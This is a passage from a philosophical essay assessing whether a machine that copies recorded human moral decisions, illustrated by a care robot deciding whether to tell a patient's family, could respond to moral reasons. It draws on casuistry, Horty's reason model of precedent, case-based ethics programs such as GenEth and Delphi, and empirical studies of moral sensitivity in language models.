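How often the machine finds a match depends on how many of the possible combinations of features appear in its record of past decisions. Thirty yes-or-no features give 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. A million past decisions could include fewer than one in a thousand of them. The machine would find matches much more often if the designers let it ignore a few differences, as the following figures show. They assume that past cases and new situations fall at random across all the combinations.

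| Differences the machine may ignore | Combinations that one past case can match | Chance that a million past cases include a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 31 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 466 | 35% |
| 3 | 4,526 | 98.5% |

If the machine may ignore three differences between a new case and a past one, it will nearly always find a match. But those differences could be in the patient's competence, his request for privacy and the danger he is in, all of which ought to prevent a match.

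Some combinations of circumstances cannot occur in real life, and a district nurse probably sees the same few dozen situations repeatedly. Gudmunsen's assumption that the record has a snapshot for "almost any circumstance" is reasonable for these common situations. Each unusual combination is rare, but there are so many that a busy robot would keep encountering them. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) notes that people, too, can live through and remember only a limited range of circumstances, so our judgement may fail us in new ones. In this respect, a machine with centuries of cases would have an advantage over any individual.

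Some situations have no precedent because the world has changed. Suppose the patient has a new pill dispenser that messages his daughter whenever he misses a dose. Telling nobody used to mean doing nothing, but now the robot would have to switch off the alert. No nurse in the record faced that choice. Gudmunsen says a machine in a changed world would be like a human time traveller, who is still morally competent even if some of her reasons are out of date. But the copying machine can only look for somebody who dealt with a dispenser, while the time traveller can ask what the dispenser does and work out what it means for the patient's secret.

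Gudmunsen does not settle what the machine should do when no past case is relevantly identical to the present one. He first says that the machine finds a relevantly identical case, but in the hostage example he has it search for the snapshots that "best match" the present situation. Some snapshot will always match best, even if it matches poorly, so a machine that used the best match would always produce an answer. It would copy a remote case as readily as a close one.

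The designers could program the machine to do nothing when no case falls within the margin. But for the care robot, doing nothing usually leaves the family uninformed, which is one of the options it has to choose between. It could instead copy what people did when they didn't know how to decide, such as phoning a senior colleague. Those situations may have nothing else in common, so the robot would have to use its own failure to find a similar case as the matching feature. This could work, and it is probably what a sensible engineer would want, but the robot would then rely on somebody else's judgement whenever no recorded case is close enough.

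Gudmunsen needs only a possible machine, so in principle he can set these difficulties aside by stipulating that the machine always finds a perfect match. But such a machine has to be possible. If finding the right match takes moral judgement, and no machine can have moral judgement, then no machine can always find the right match. Stipulating one therefore assumes that the sceptic is wrong.

The defender could avoid this by stipulating that every match is an exact duplicate in every detail. The machine would then need no standard of relevance, but human history doesn't contain a duplicate of every situation that might come up, so the record could not come from history. This version shows at most that such a machine is logically possible, which is almost no help to an engineer. A real machine would have to search an incomplete record for imperfect matches, and its value would depend on how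 often it chose the right one.

### Learning what matters from examples

A learned measure of similarity has to work for situations outside its training data. Graff doubts that it reliably will, and illustrates the problem with a robot that learned to react to bread. People continue a set of examples in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing. These are part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life, roughly the natural reactions and shared practices that people rely on when they teach and learn. Machines do not share this form of life, so a machine may generalise from the same examples in ways its teachers did not intend or expect.

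Suppose one patient pushes his tablets away, another hides them under his tongue, and a third tries to take them but can't swallow. An experienced nurse would group the first two together, because both are refusing. She knows what it is like to be nagged and to gag on a pill. A network might group the first patient with the third, because in both cases the tablets end up back on the tray. If a robot using this network then copied a nurse who had patiently persuaded a reluctant patient to take his tablets, it would be coaxing the third patient, who needs his medicine in liquid form.

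The argument shows that there is a risk, but not how large it is. A shared form of life may explain why people agree, but it may not be the only thing that could produce agreement. A network trained on human writing also has a lot of second-hand contact with human life, including many accounts of nagging and of pills that won't go down. Training on such accounts is different from having a throat, but whether the difference leads to bad matches is an empirical question. Schieman says the same about whether AI research can overcome the difficulties he finds in following rules.

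This reply is correct but incomplete, because Graff's argument affects how much evidence we should ask for. When a student nurse handles twenty patients well, we assume she will handle the next one sensibly, partly because she is human and we know roughly how people go wrong. We know less about how a network goes wrong, so twenty good matches are weaker evidence about the twenty-first. The designers would need to test it on a wide range of cases, including ones that no person would find difficult.

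### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on language models. Kilov and colleagues use "moral sensitivity" to mean the ability to pick out morally relevant features from unfiltered information. They complain that most tests do not measure this ability because whoever wrote the test case has already picked out the features. A typical author leaves out irrelevant details, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends by asking for a choice. They call this pre-highlighting. The table of four features is an extreme example, and a case base of neatly written anecdotes would be another.

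Two experiments tested six models. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario. Several hundred other people then compared the answers two at a time. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. The second used 12 new ones, written without morally loaded language and with the relevant features placed among irrelevant details.

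The researchers report their results as log-odds, with the human answers set at zero. A score of β means raters would prefer the model's answer to the human one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). The following percentages are these probabilities for picking out the relevant features.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
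| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published scenarios, four of the six models did better than people and none did significantly worse. On the new scenarios, three did worse and none did better. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. None of the six differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. So the models had the most trouble with the part of the task that matters most for a machine that matches new situations to past ones.

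The reversal is smaller than it sounds, since raters would still prefer even Claude's answers about two times in five. It also has several possible causes. The new scenarios were untidier, but the models also could not have seen them in training. Different members of the public answered them, so the human answers may have been better the second time. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had helped rewrite the scenarios. Kilov and colleagues add that differences in style may have influenced the raters, and that 12 scenarios about personal dilemmas don't cover all of morality. In the second experiment they also collected answers from professional philosophers, which raters liked no better than the public's, so either philosophers have no special skill at this or lay raters can't detect it.

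All six models are now old. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant stories before moral scenarios. Some were pleasant, such as a picnic, and some unpleasant, such as a foul smell. With one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the unpleasant stories reduced the average probability of the rule-following choice by over 30 per cent, even in clear-cut cases like whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. However, pleasant and neutral stories reduced it too, so some of the effect came from adding any story at all. Two of the other three models were also small, and the third, the larger GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect in many of the comparisons. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. If the care robot used a model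 with this weakness to find its matches, a bad smell in the patient's kitchen might change which nurse it copied.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 computer-generated scenarios. The models then did the same with distractions added, including some of the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. The researchers used another model to turn each list into 4,096 numbers, then calculated how closely the two sets of numbers agreed, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for their lists from unrelated scenarios. Larger and newer models did better. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the substance of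 the list.

That is encouraging, but the scoring model is also a learned measure of similarity, so the test relies on the kind of tool whose reliability is in question. Unrelated lists score 0.61, so small moral differences may hardly affect the result. Kilov and colleagues accept that the change in the number of features might reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect. When they checked whether it could detect large failures, a much weaker model scored close to the level for unrelated lists.

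The test also covers only half of what a matching machine must do, which is to ignore differences that don't matter. The machine must also react to small differences that do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this by changing a few words in moral scenarios. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, whereas the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Newer ones may do better, but stable answers despite distractions would not show that they do. A copying machine with this fault would treat the two campaigns as an excellent match, since their descriptions differ by only one word.

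Designers also can't check the matching just by seeing whether the machine reaches the same verdicts as people. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models broadly reproduced some of the patterns in people's overall judgements but attributed different motives to the same conduct. In four of the five models, competitive motives affected judgements of character less than they did for people. Similarly, the care robot could agree with the nurse about a hundred patients and disagree about the next because it had been matching on something she never considered.

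## Reasoning from cases: casuistry, precedent and programs that use them

Theologians and judges reasoned from cases for centuries before anyone tried to make a computer do it. They had to use past cases to decide new ones that differed from them, as a machine that copies moral decisions must, and they did it without a complete moral code. If their methods work without principles, a machine might use them in situations that nobody has written rules for.

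### Paradigm cases and analogies

Casuistry approaches a difficult moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers are clear. Catholic theologians, many of them Jesuits, developed it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and its reputation suffered after Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of using it to excuse almost anything. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked for an American national commission on research with human subjects, whose members often agreed about particular kinds of experiment while giving different reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of their verdicts on cases than of any principle behind them. But the members may have agreed because they compromised, or because they shared a principle they had trouble putting into words.

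A casuist starts from paradigm cases, in which the right answer is obvious. If the district nurse finds a patient unconscious beside an empty pill bottle, she calls an ambulance and then his family. If a lucid patient skips a vitamin tablet and asks her to keep it to herself, she tells no one. The casuist then changes the details of these cases one at a time. The tablet might be for blood pressure, or he might have skipped it all week, or he might feel dizzy when he stands up. After each change, the casuist asks whether it matters and which paradigm the case now resembles more.

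The verdict is presumptive, meaning it stands unless somebody points to a circumstance that defeats it. Casuists also use maxims, such as "keep a patient's confidence", but treat them as reliable only in typical circumstances, which the paradigms illustrate.

A casuist has to say why two cases are alike. If the nurse treats one missed blood-pressure tablet like the missed vitamin, she might explain that the patient is lucid and that one missed dose will do him no lasting harm. A colleague who has read the chart can reply that the patient has missed five. Nobody can challenge the copying machine's comparison in this way, because the machine gives no reason for it. It can repeat the reasons an earlier nurse gave for keeping quiet, but those reasons don't explain why her patient's case should govern this one.

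The nurse's explanation also sounds rather general. If the harmlessness of one missed dose matters here, it should normally matter with the next patient too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* raises a related puzzle about why the similarity of two situations should be a reason to treat them the same way. A casuist can answer that the facts that justified the first verdict are present again and justify the second, so the similarity itself is not the reason. But then anyone who could see what those facts justified would seem not to need the past case.

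One reply is that the facts often don't settle what to do. They may show that danger is a reason to call the family and a request for privacy is a reason not to, without showing which reason should prevail. A past decision can settle that, and legal theorists have worked out quite precisely how.

### How a past decision constrains a new one

In common-law countries, earlier court decisions bind later courts. *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that precedents create a special kind of reason rather than a rule. A court weighs the reasons in front of it, and later courts must decide their own cases on the assumption that it weighed them correctly. A later court may also "distinguish" an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some important way. If each decision laid down a rule, distinguishing would add an exception to it, and a rule that later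 courts can keep adding exceptions to doesn't seem to bind them much.

The philosopher John Horty has turned this idea into a formal account, the reason model, which he defends in *Supporting the Reason Model* (2025). In this model, a case is a set of factors, each favouring one side. The court decides for one side and gives the factors it relied on as its reason. In doing so, it ranks that reason above all the losing side's factors taken together. A later court may decide either way, as long as its decision does not contradict the existing rankings.

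Suppose that two factors favour alerting a patient's family, serious danger (*D*) and confusion (*C*). Two others favour silence, a request for privacy (*P*) and an overbearing family (*O*). In the past case the patient was in danger and had asked for privacy, and the nurse alerted his family because of the danger. Her decision ranks danger above privacy, which we can write as

{*P*} < {*D*}

Now the robot has a patient who is in danger, is confused, and has made the same request.

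1. The only factor on the side of silence is the request, so the robot could keep quiet only because of *P*.
2. That would rank *P* above danger and confusion together, and so above danger alone: {*D*} < {*P*}.
3. This contradicts the nurse's ranking, so the robot must alert the family.

The next patient is in danger and has asked for privacy, but he is not confused and his family is overbearing. If the robot keeps quiet because of both the request and the family, its ranking is {*D*} < {*P*, *O*}. This is compatible with the nurse's ranking, {*P*} < {*D*}, because the two factors together may outweigh the danger even though the request alone does not. The robot may therefore distinguish the nurse's case, or it may follow her and call. Either decision adds a new ranking to the record.

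A measure that counts differences would treat these situations quite differently, as the following comparison shows.

| New situation | Features that differ from the past case | Does the past decision settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, request, confusion | 1 | Yes, alert the family |
| Danger, request, overbearing family | 1 | No |
| Request, no danger | 1 | No |
| Danger, confusion, no request | 2 | Yes, alert the family |

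A copying machine that allowed one difference from the original case would call the family in the first three situations, even though the third patient is in no danger. It would find no match for the fourth, where the reasons for calling are stronger than in the original. The reason model avoids both mistakes because it takes account of which side each difference favours, and it needs no numerical weights.

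The machine does need to know the nurse's reason. Suppose her patient had been confused as well as in danger. If she called because of the danger alone, her decision would also settle the case of a lucid patient in the same danger who asks for privacy. If she called because he was both in danger and confused, her decision would leave the lucid patient's case open. Gudmunsen's snapshots record only circumstances and conduct, which are the same either way. His machine could look for her reason in anything she happened to say. Otherwise it would have to assume she relied on every factor in favour of calling, which is safe but makes her decision apply to fewer new cases.

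### Is a ranking already a principle?

"Serious danger outweighs a request for privacy" looks very much like a moral principle. It applies to patients the nurse has never met, and a staff handbook could include it. We can also restate the reason model in terms of defeasible rules, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. So reasoning from precedent still involves some generalisation.

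A ranking settles far fewer cases than a code, though. The four factors can combine in 16 ways, and the nurse's decision settles only the four in which there is danger and no overbearing family. It leaves open whether confusion alone would justify a call, or whether a bullying son is a good enough reason for silence. Each new decision settles a few more combinations, and people can use the rankings before every combination is settled. McDowell's objection to codes doesn't apply in the same way, because no one claims that the rankings on record are complete.

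The reason model identifies which decisions are consistent with past cases. Where it allows two, a judge chooses between them using her own judgement. A robot could toss a coin instead and still be consistent with every past decision, though the result of its first toss would then bind it in later cases. A sceptic who says that machines lack judgement can accept the whole model and object that it leaves these open cases to judgement.

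Another assumption of the model is that each factor always favours the same side, which holists about reasons deny. A patient's request for privacy usually favours silence, but if he is secretly saving up his tablets to take them all at once, the request is a further cause for alarm. The designers could add a factor for hoarding tablets, but that brings back the problem of listing everything that might matter.

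Lawyers have reasons for following precedent that the robot may lack. People need to know in advance what the courts will do, and a litigant who loses can fairly complain if another won with the same case. *Reasons Holism and the Shared View of Precedent* argues that these reasons, too, may favour following precedent in some situations and not in others. It suggests treating them as conventional reasons, so that this variation does not threaten the practice of following precedent. No such convention gives a district nurse authority over her colleagues' later decisions. Her phone call is at most evidence of what was right, and only as good as her judgement. If she was wrong, decisions made to be consistent with hers will repeat her mistake. Courts can overrule a bad precedent, but Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, thinks computer algorithms based on past judgements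 cannot do this.

### Early programs that compared and classified cases

In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley wrote Truth-Teller, a program that compared dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first encoded each dilemma for the program, including the reasons for and against telling the truth. Truth-Teller matched the reasons in two cases and produced a short text about the morally relevant similarities and differences, without recommending what anyone should do. Professional ethicists who graded its comparisons found many of them reasonable, but gave higher grades to comparisons written by people.

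McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used decisions by the ethics board of an American engineering society. The board applies a professional code, with provisions such as the duty to put public safety first, and publishes its reasoning. A user entered a new case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO found past cases with similar events, compared them more closely with the new one, and listed the cases and code provisions that seemed relevant. In McLaren's tests it did this better than ordinary text-search programs. He thought an abstract provision got much of its meaning from the cases in which the board had applied it, so an engineer would learn what "public safety" covers by reading about cases such as collapsed roofs and contaminated wells.

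These programs are closer to casuistry than the copying machine is, because they produce the grounds for a comparison. But they leave most of the moral judgment to people. The person entering a case must decide what to include, and Anderson and Anderson (2015) note in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that SIROCCO predicts which cases and principles are relevant "without making judgments".

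Guarini's network, which learned from college students' intuitions, did make judgements. It classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. It did not compare cases or give reasons for its classifications. Guarini wanted to test Dancy's suggestion that moral learning might need no principles. He concluded that a network could classify some cases without using any, but that principles best explain how people *re*classify cases. Someone who approves of one killing and condemns another much like it may notice the conflict and change her mind about one of them, whereas Guarini's classifier would have kept giving both answers until somebody retrained it.

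### Getting a principle out of cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built GenEth, a program that works out a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. A robot can then use the principle to choose between actions. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus.

Each case in GenEth compares two actions, each scored for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Ethicists say which action is better. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead of him, and an automated system could take control. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving him alone reverses these scores. The ethicists prefer taking control, which is 2 points ahead on lane-keeping and 2 points behind on autonomy.

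GenEth starts from the assumption that every action is as good as every other. It then narrows this until the resulting principle agrees with all the verdicts. Six driving cases produced a principle with five conditions, and an action is preferable to another if it meets any one of them:

- it does better at staying in lane
- it does better at preventing a collision
- it does better at preventing imminent harm to people
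- it does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm
- it is at most 1 point worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

We can test this on a case not among the six. A driver swerves out of his lane to miss a child, and the system could take control and hold the car in lane. Taking control meets the first condition because it is better at keeping the car in lane. Leaving the driver alone meets the third because it prevents harm. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie, so the system could do either.

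Anderson and Anderson expect cases beyond the first six to refine the principle. Adding the case of the swerving driver would fix this fault. But somebody has to think of that case first, and checking the principle against the cases it came from wouldn't reveal the gap, because it agrees with all of them.

GenEth handles conflicts between verdicts well. If ethicists approve of an action in one case and condemn it in another with identical scores, the program detects a contradiction. Unless one verdict is mistaken, the cases must differ in some way that the scores leave out, so the ethicists have to add a feature or a finer scale. The copying machine has no such procedure for matching snapshots in which people did opposite things. Such a conflict could be a useful sign that its standard of likeness has missed a difference, provided that someone was there to look for it.

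To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and whether to reconsider treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 responses, or 88 per cent. One ethicist worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions had also been training cases, so this is only partly a test of new situations. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question. They disagreed with it most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept his refusal as final, which is rather like the care robot's problem.

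The Andersons tried an earlier version of the approach on a small Nao robot that reminded people to take medicine. An overseer entered when a dose was due, how much harm or lost benefit would follow from missing it, and how soon. The robot updated its duty scores as the hours passed. In a scenario they imagine for a future robot, a resident puts off his medicine because he is busy talking, and the robot accepts this. When he ignores a second reminder and would soon be in pain, it fetches a nurse. A supervisor could trace that decision to a clause of the robot's principle, and the clause to the cases behind it. If the resident had asked for privacy, the robot would have needed agreed cases about confidentiality before its principle could take his request into account.

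### Delphi's moral textbook

Six cases are very few. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They gave it no stated principles.

Most of the Norm Bank comes from a single dataset of everyday situations and rules of thumb. The rest consists of short stories with moral and immoral actions, clear-cut moral scenarios, and social media posts that people had labelled for prejudice. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that much of the source text came from Reddit, especially from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The 1.7 million entries represent a smaller number of human decisions,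 because the Norm Bank's developers multiplied their material by combining actions with different contexts, turning statements into questions and reversing judgements. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the new statement with an answer that disagreed.

Delphi was built on a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, that other researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. Common sense matters because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, a person has to know about electricity to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. Delphi's developers then trained the model on the Norm Bank. The finished system takes a short description and returns a label (good, bad or a matter for the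 individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude".

Delphi's accuracy was 92.8 per cent on Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training. The team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives 60.2 per cent for the language model GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, neither of which was specially trained for the task. Those models are now several generations old. The comparison also favoured Delphi, since the test examples came from the same datasets as its training examples.

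A better test added context to simple actions. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong", but killing a bear to save a child was "it's okay", and killing one to please a child was "it's wrong" again. Across all 259 situations, Delphi's judgements always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases the size of the shift agreed too. However, the descriptions contained little except the features that mattered, which is the pre-highlighting that Kilov and colleagues complain about.

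When the team put Delphi online, the public soon found its weak points. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the website had a disclaimer. The developers said that it had trouble judging unlawful acts. Discover Magazine quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Delphi's answers also reflected the prejudices of the people who supplied its data.

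### Criticism of the Delphi experiment

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project as well as its mistakes. They argue that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. They also doubt that a snippet of text can represent a situation. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger", but the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it.

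Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions in their data, citing psychologists who find no coherent line between convention and morality. That may accurately describe how people judge, but a care robot still needs the distinction. A patient who takes his tablets with beer is being unwise, while a nurse who tells his neighbours about it wrongs him. If a machine's record gave both acts the same label, the machine could not identify which one gave it a reason to interfere.

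The critics mainly object that Delphi turns description into prescription. Its developers said it described people's moral views. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" prescribes how people should behave, whatever its makers intended. Delphi also treats the average opinion as correct. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox, they say, because the ox has a weight we can check. People change their moral views through argument, and they can't argue with an average.

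This objection is too quick if a system only predicts moral judgements. An opinion poll can show that most people oppose lying without being a recommendation to be honest, and we could read Delphi's answers in the same way. The 2025 paper supports this reading by describing Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, and it says that Delphi is not ready to guide people's daily decisions. But this defence works only while nobody acts on the predictions. A robot that keeps a patient's secret because most people would approve is using the average as its standard of conduct. The copying machine avoids this objection because it follows one person at a time instead of averaging, but that person may have been alone in thinking as she did.

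### Looking up a case and learning from it

Delphi judged the bear case from its settings alone, as trained models do, without looking it up in the Norm Bank. Experiments with smaller training sets show that it did more than a lookup table could. With only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, at most about 1,700, its accuracy was 86.9 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent with the full set. A table with 1,700 rows would contain very few of the nearly 100,000 situations in the test.

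Delphi had already learned a great deal from ordinary text and common-sense questions, so the small set of moral examples can't have taught it most of what it needed. The first few may mainly have shown it what sort of answer people wanted. A machine that copies past decisions has no such background unless its designers build one into the matching step, so we can infer little from Delphi's accuracy about how well a machine could do with a case base alone.

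The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Training on a mixture of simple actions and actions in context gave 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.1 per cent for a set seven times larger that contained only simple actions. "Speaking" and "speaking loudly in a library" together show how context changes a verdict, which no number of entries like "speaking" could do. In a case base, likewise, a thousand routine visits might help the care robot less than a few pairs of cases in which one changed circumstance led the nurse to decide differently.

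The two methods also differ in how easily a bad example can be removed. If the robot has copied a careless nurse, an engineer can find her case, delete it and be sure that the robot will never copy it again. A trained model doesn't store her decision in any one place. To remove its influence properly, the engineer has to retrain the model without it, and even then the model might reach the same verdict from other examples.

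Some systems fall between the two. GPT-3's accuracy on the Norm Bank rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers put a few examples in front of each question. Its settings stayed the same, so it was using the examples when it answered, as the copying machine uses its cases. But it had no instruction to find the nearest case and repeat the answer, and nobody could say how much each example had contributed. An engineer building something like Gudmunsen's machine today would probably combine the methods, using a search to find similar past cases and a language model to read them. Whether such a system copied or judged would depend on how freely the model could depart from those cases.

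### Adding principles to examples

Delphi's developers accept that examples are not enough. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we could discover people's moral principles by studying their considered judgements on many cases. He later argued that theory must "work from both ends", with principles and judgements correcting each other.

Jiang and colleagues tried this in Delphi-Hybrid, a system that adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It works in four steps.

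1. It rewords the description of an event and breaks it into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the event, the rewordings and the parts. The rules judge them too, with help from another model that infers likely causes and effects.
3. The system links any judgements that are logically at odds, such as opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same event.
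4. It searches for the overall verdict that leaves the least conflict.

On its own, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as morally neutral. The hybrid system rated it negative because many other judgements in the network counted against it. The rules improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions from the public website, for which relevant examples were sparse, but reduced it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary Norm Bank examples. An engineer could also inspect the network and see which judgements had led to the verdict, which was impossible with Delphi alone.

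Before applying Gert's rules, the researchers had to write several versions of each, because "do not kill" might refer to the whole event or only to one part of it. The last step also checks for consistency, as Horty's model does, but consistent judgements can all be wrong. If Delphi and the rules had both left out a patient's wish for privacy, their judgements would have agreed despite the omission.

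Developers of large language models now routinely combine principles and examples. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain general principles for how the company's models should behave, along with sample conversations that show better and worse replies. Like the engineering board's decisions about its code, the samples show readers what an abstract provision requires in particular cases. A model that has learned from the principles and the samples may handle a new request well, but it still has to work out which principle applies and which sample the request resembles.

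## Responsiveness to moral reasons: does the copier have it?

Truth-Teller could compare dilemmas and Delphi could predict what most people would say about them, but neither ability shows that a program responds to moral reasons. The best-known account of what that takes comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that for a person to be morally responsible for an act, it must come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. They call this process a mechanism, which might be careful deliberation, a habit or a craving.

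Fischer and Ravizza test a mechanism's responsiveness to reasons by keeping it the same and imagining circumstances that give the agent a good reason to do something else. They look for receptivity, the ability to recognise that reason, and reactivity, the ability to act on it.

Fischer and Ravizza set a high standard for receptivity. In one of their examples, a man kills people on a ferry with a sabre, and would have stopped only if he had noticed a passenger smoking a Gambier pipe. Nobody could make sense of a person who saw that as the only reason to stop. So they require that the reasons an agent would recognise form a pattern an outsider could understand, given the agent's values and beliefs. The pattern must have some basis in reality, and some of the reasons must be moral. A clever animal that avoids whatever gets it punished would not meet this standard.

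The standard for reactivity is much lower, because people often see what they should do and don't do it. A man who knows he should stop drinking and pours another glass still counts as reactive if he would stop for a good reason in some possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza think an agent who can react to one such reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man too agoraphobic to attend his daughter's wedding next door. The man would leave his house only if it were on fire.

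An agent makes a mechanism his own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. He comes to see himself as someone whose choices affect the world, accepts that other people may fairly praise or blame him for them, and bases this view of himself on evidence. If a scientist secretly implanted a new decision process in his brain, he would not have taken responsibility for that process.

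### How the copying machine measures up

If the copying machine's mechanism includes the particular snapshot its search found, the care robot could only have done what the nurse in that snapshot did. It makes more sense to count the whole procedure of finding and copying a snapshot as the mechanism, since that is what would run if the circumstances changed. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no general method for telling one mechanism from another, so this choice is a matter of judgement.

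The robot has an unusual problem with receptivity, because its conduct comes from many people. Suppose we measure the danger to a patient from 1 to 10. Half the nurses in the record ring the family when the danger reaches 4, and the other half wait until it reaches 6. Each nurse's conduct is easy to understand. But at each of levels 4 and 5, the robot is equally likely to copy either kind of nurse. The chance that it rings at 4 but not at 5 is therefore ½ × ½, or one in four, though no nurse in the record would do that. It never rings below 4 and always rings from 6 upwards. So the robot's conduct forms an understandable pattern where people agree, and becomes erratic where they don't. Gudmunsen's reply about erratic negotiators is that most of them respond to much the same considerations, which amounts to saying that the range of disagreement is narrow.

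Reactivity looks easier, because the robot carries out whatever decision it finds and has no weakness of will. But it can copy other people's weakness. If a nurse recognised that she ought to ring but put it off because her shift was ending, the snapshot shows only that she didn't ring. The robot goes directly from match to action, so it is hard to say when it has recognised anything.

The robot's response to one moral reason also doesn't show that it can respond to others. Gudmunsen cites Fischer and Ravizza for the view that an agent who can respond to one moral reason can presumably respond to many. This is plausible for people, who learn about danger, promises and privacy together. But the robot's response to danger comes from one set of snapshots and its response to promises from another, so an engineer could delete the snapshots about promises without changing how the robot responds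 to danger.

The machine clearly fails the ownership requirement. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to see itself as a fair target for blame, and if the machine said "that was my fault" it would only be repeating a nurse's apology. Gudmunsen says the database is as much the machine's own as a brain is a person's, but the requirement does not concern where the mechanism is. Failing it counts against the machine being responsible, which Gudmunsen doesn't claim it is. A system could have the other two abilities without meeting this requirement.

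### Gudmunsen's argument, step by step

Gudmunsen does not apply Fischer and Ravizza's tests himself. His argument runs as follows.

1. Moral reasons rest on the empirical facts of a situation, so situations that are alike in all the relevant facts contain the same moral reasons.
2. The machine finds a past situation that is like the present one in all those facts.
3. So the reasons that the person in the record faced are present again now.
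4. That person identified those reasons and responded to them.
5. The machine does what that person did.
6. So the machine responds to the same reasons as well as the person did.
7. People typically respond adequately, so the machine does too.

The opening claim is widely accepted, but the robot's sensors may not detect the relevant facts. If the patient made the nurse promise in March never to ring his son, the sensors can't detect that promise in September. Both the record and the robot's memory have to include it.

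The fourth step is sometimes false. A nurse may have kept a patient's secret only because she had lost his daughter's number, and the snapshot would look the same as if she had kept it out of respect for his wishes. Gudmunsen can answer that such cases are exceptions. He says the machine could be incompetent on average only if the average person were too, and the average person sets the standard. This assumes that matching adds no mistakes. If nurses act well 95 per cent of the time and the robot finds a proper match 90 per cent of the time, it will copy a good decision from a proper match only 85.5 per cent of the time.

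The move to the sixth step is less secure. Suppose a man leaves a cinema because everyone around him is leaving. They have smelled smoke and he hasn't. The smoke is a reason for him to leave too, but he is responding to the crowd. Still, he isn't completely insensitive to smoke, because without it the others would have stayed and he would have stayed with them.

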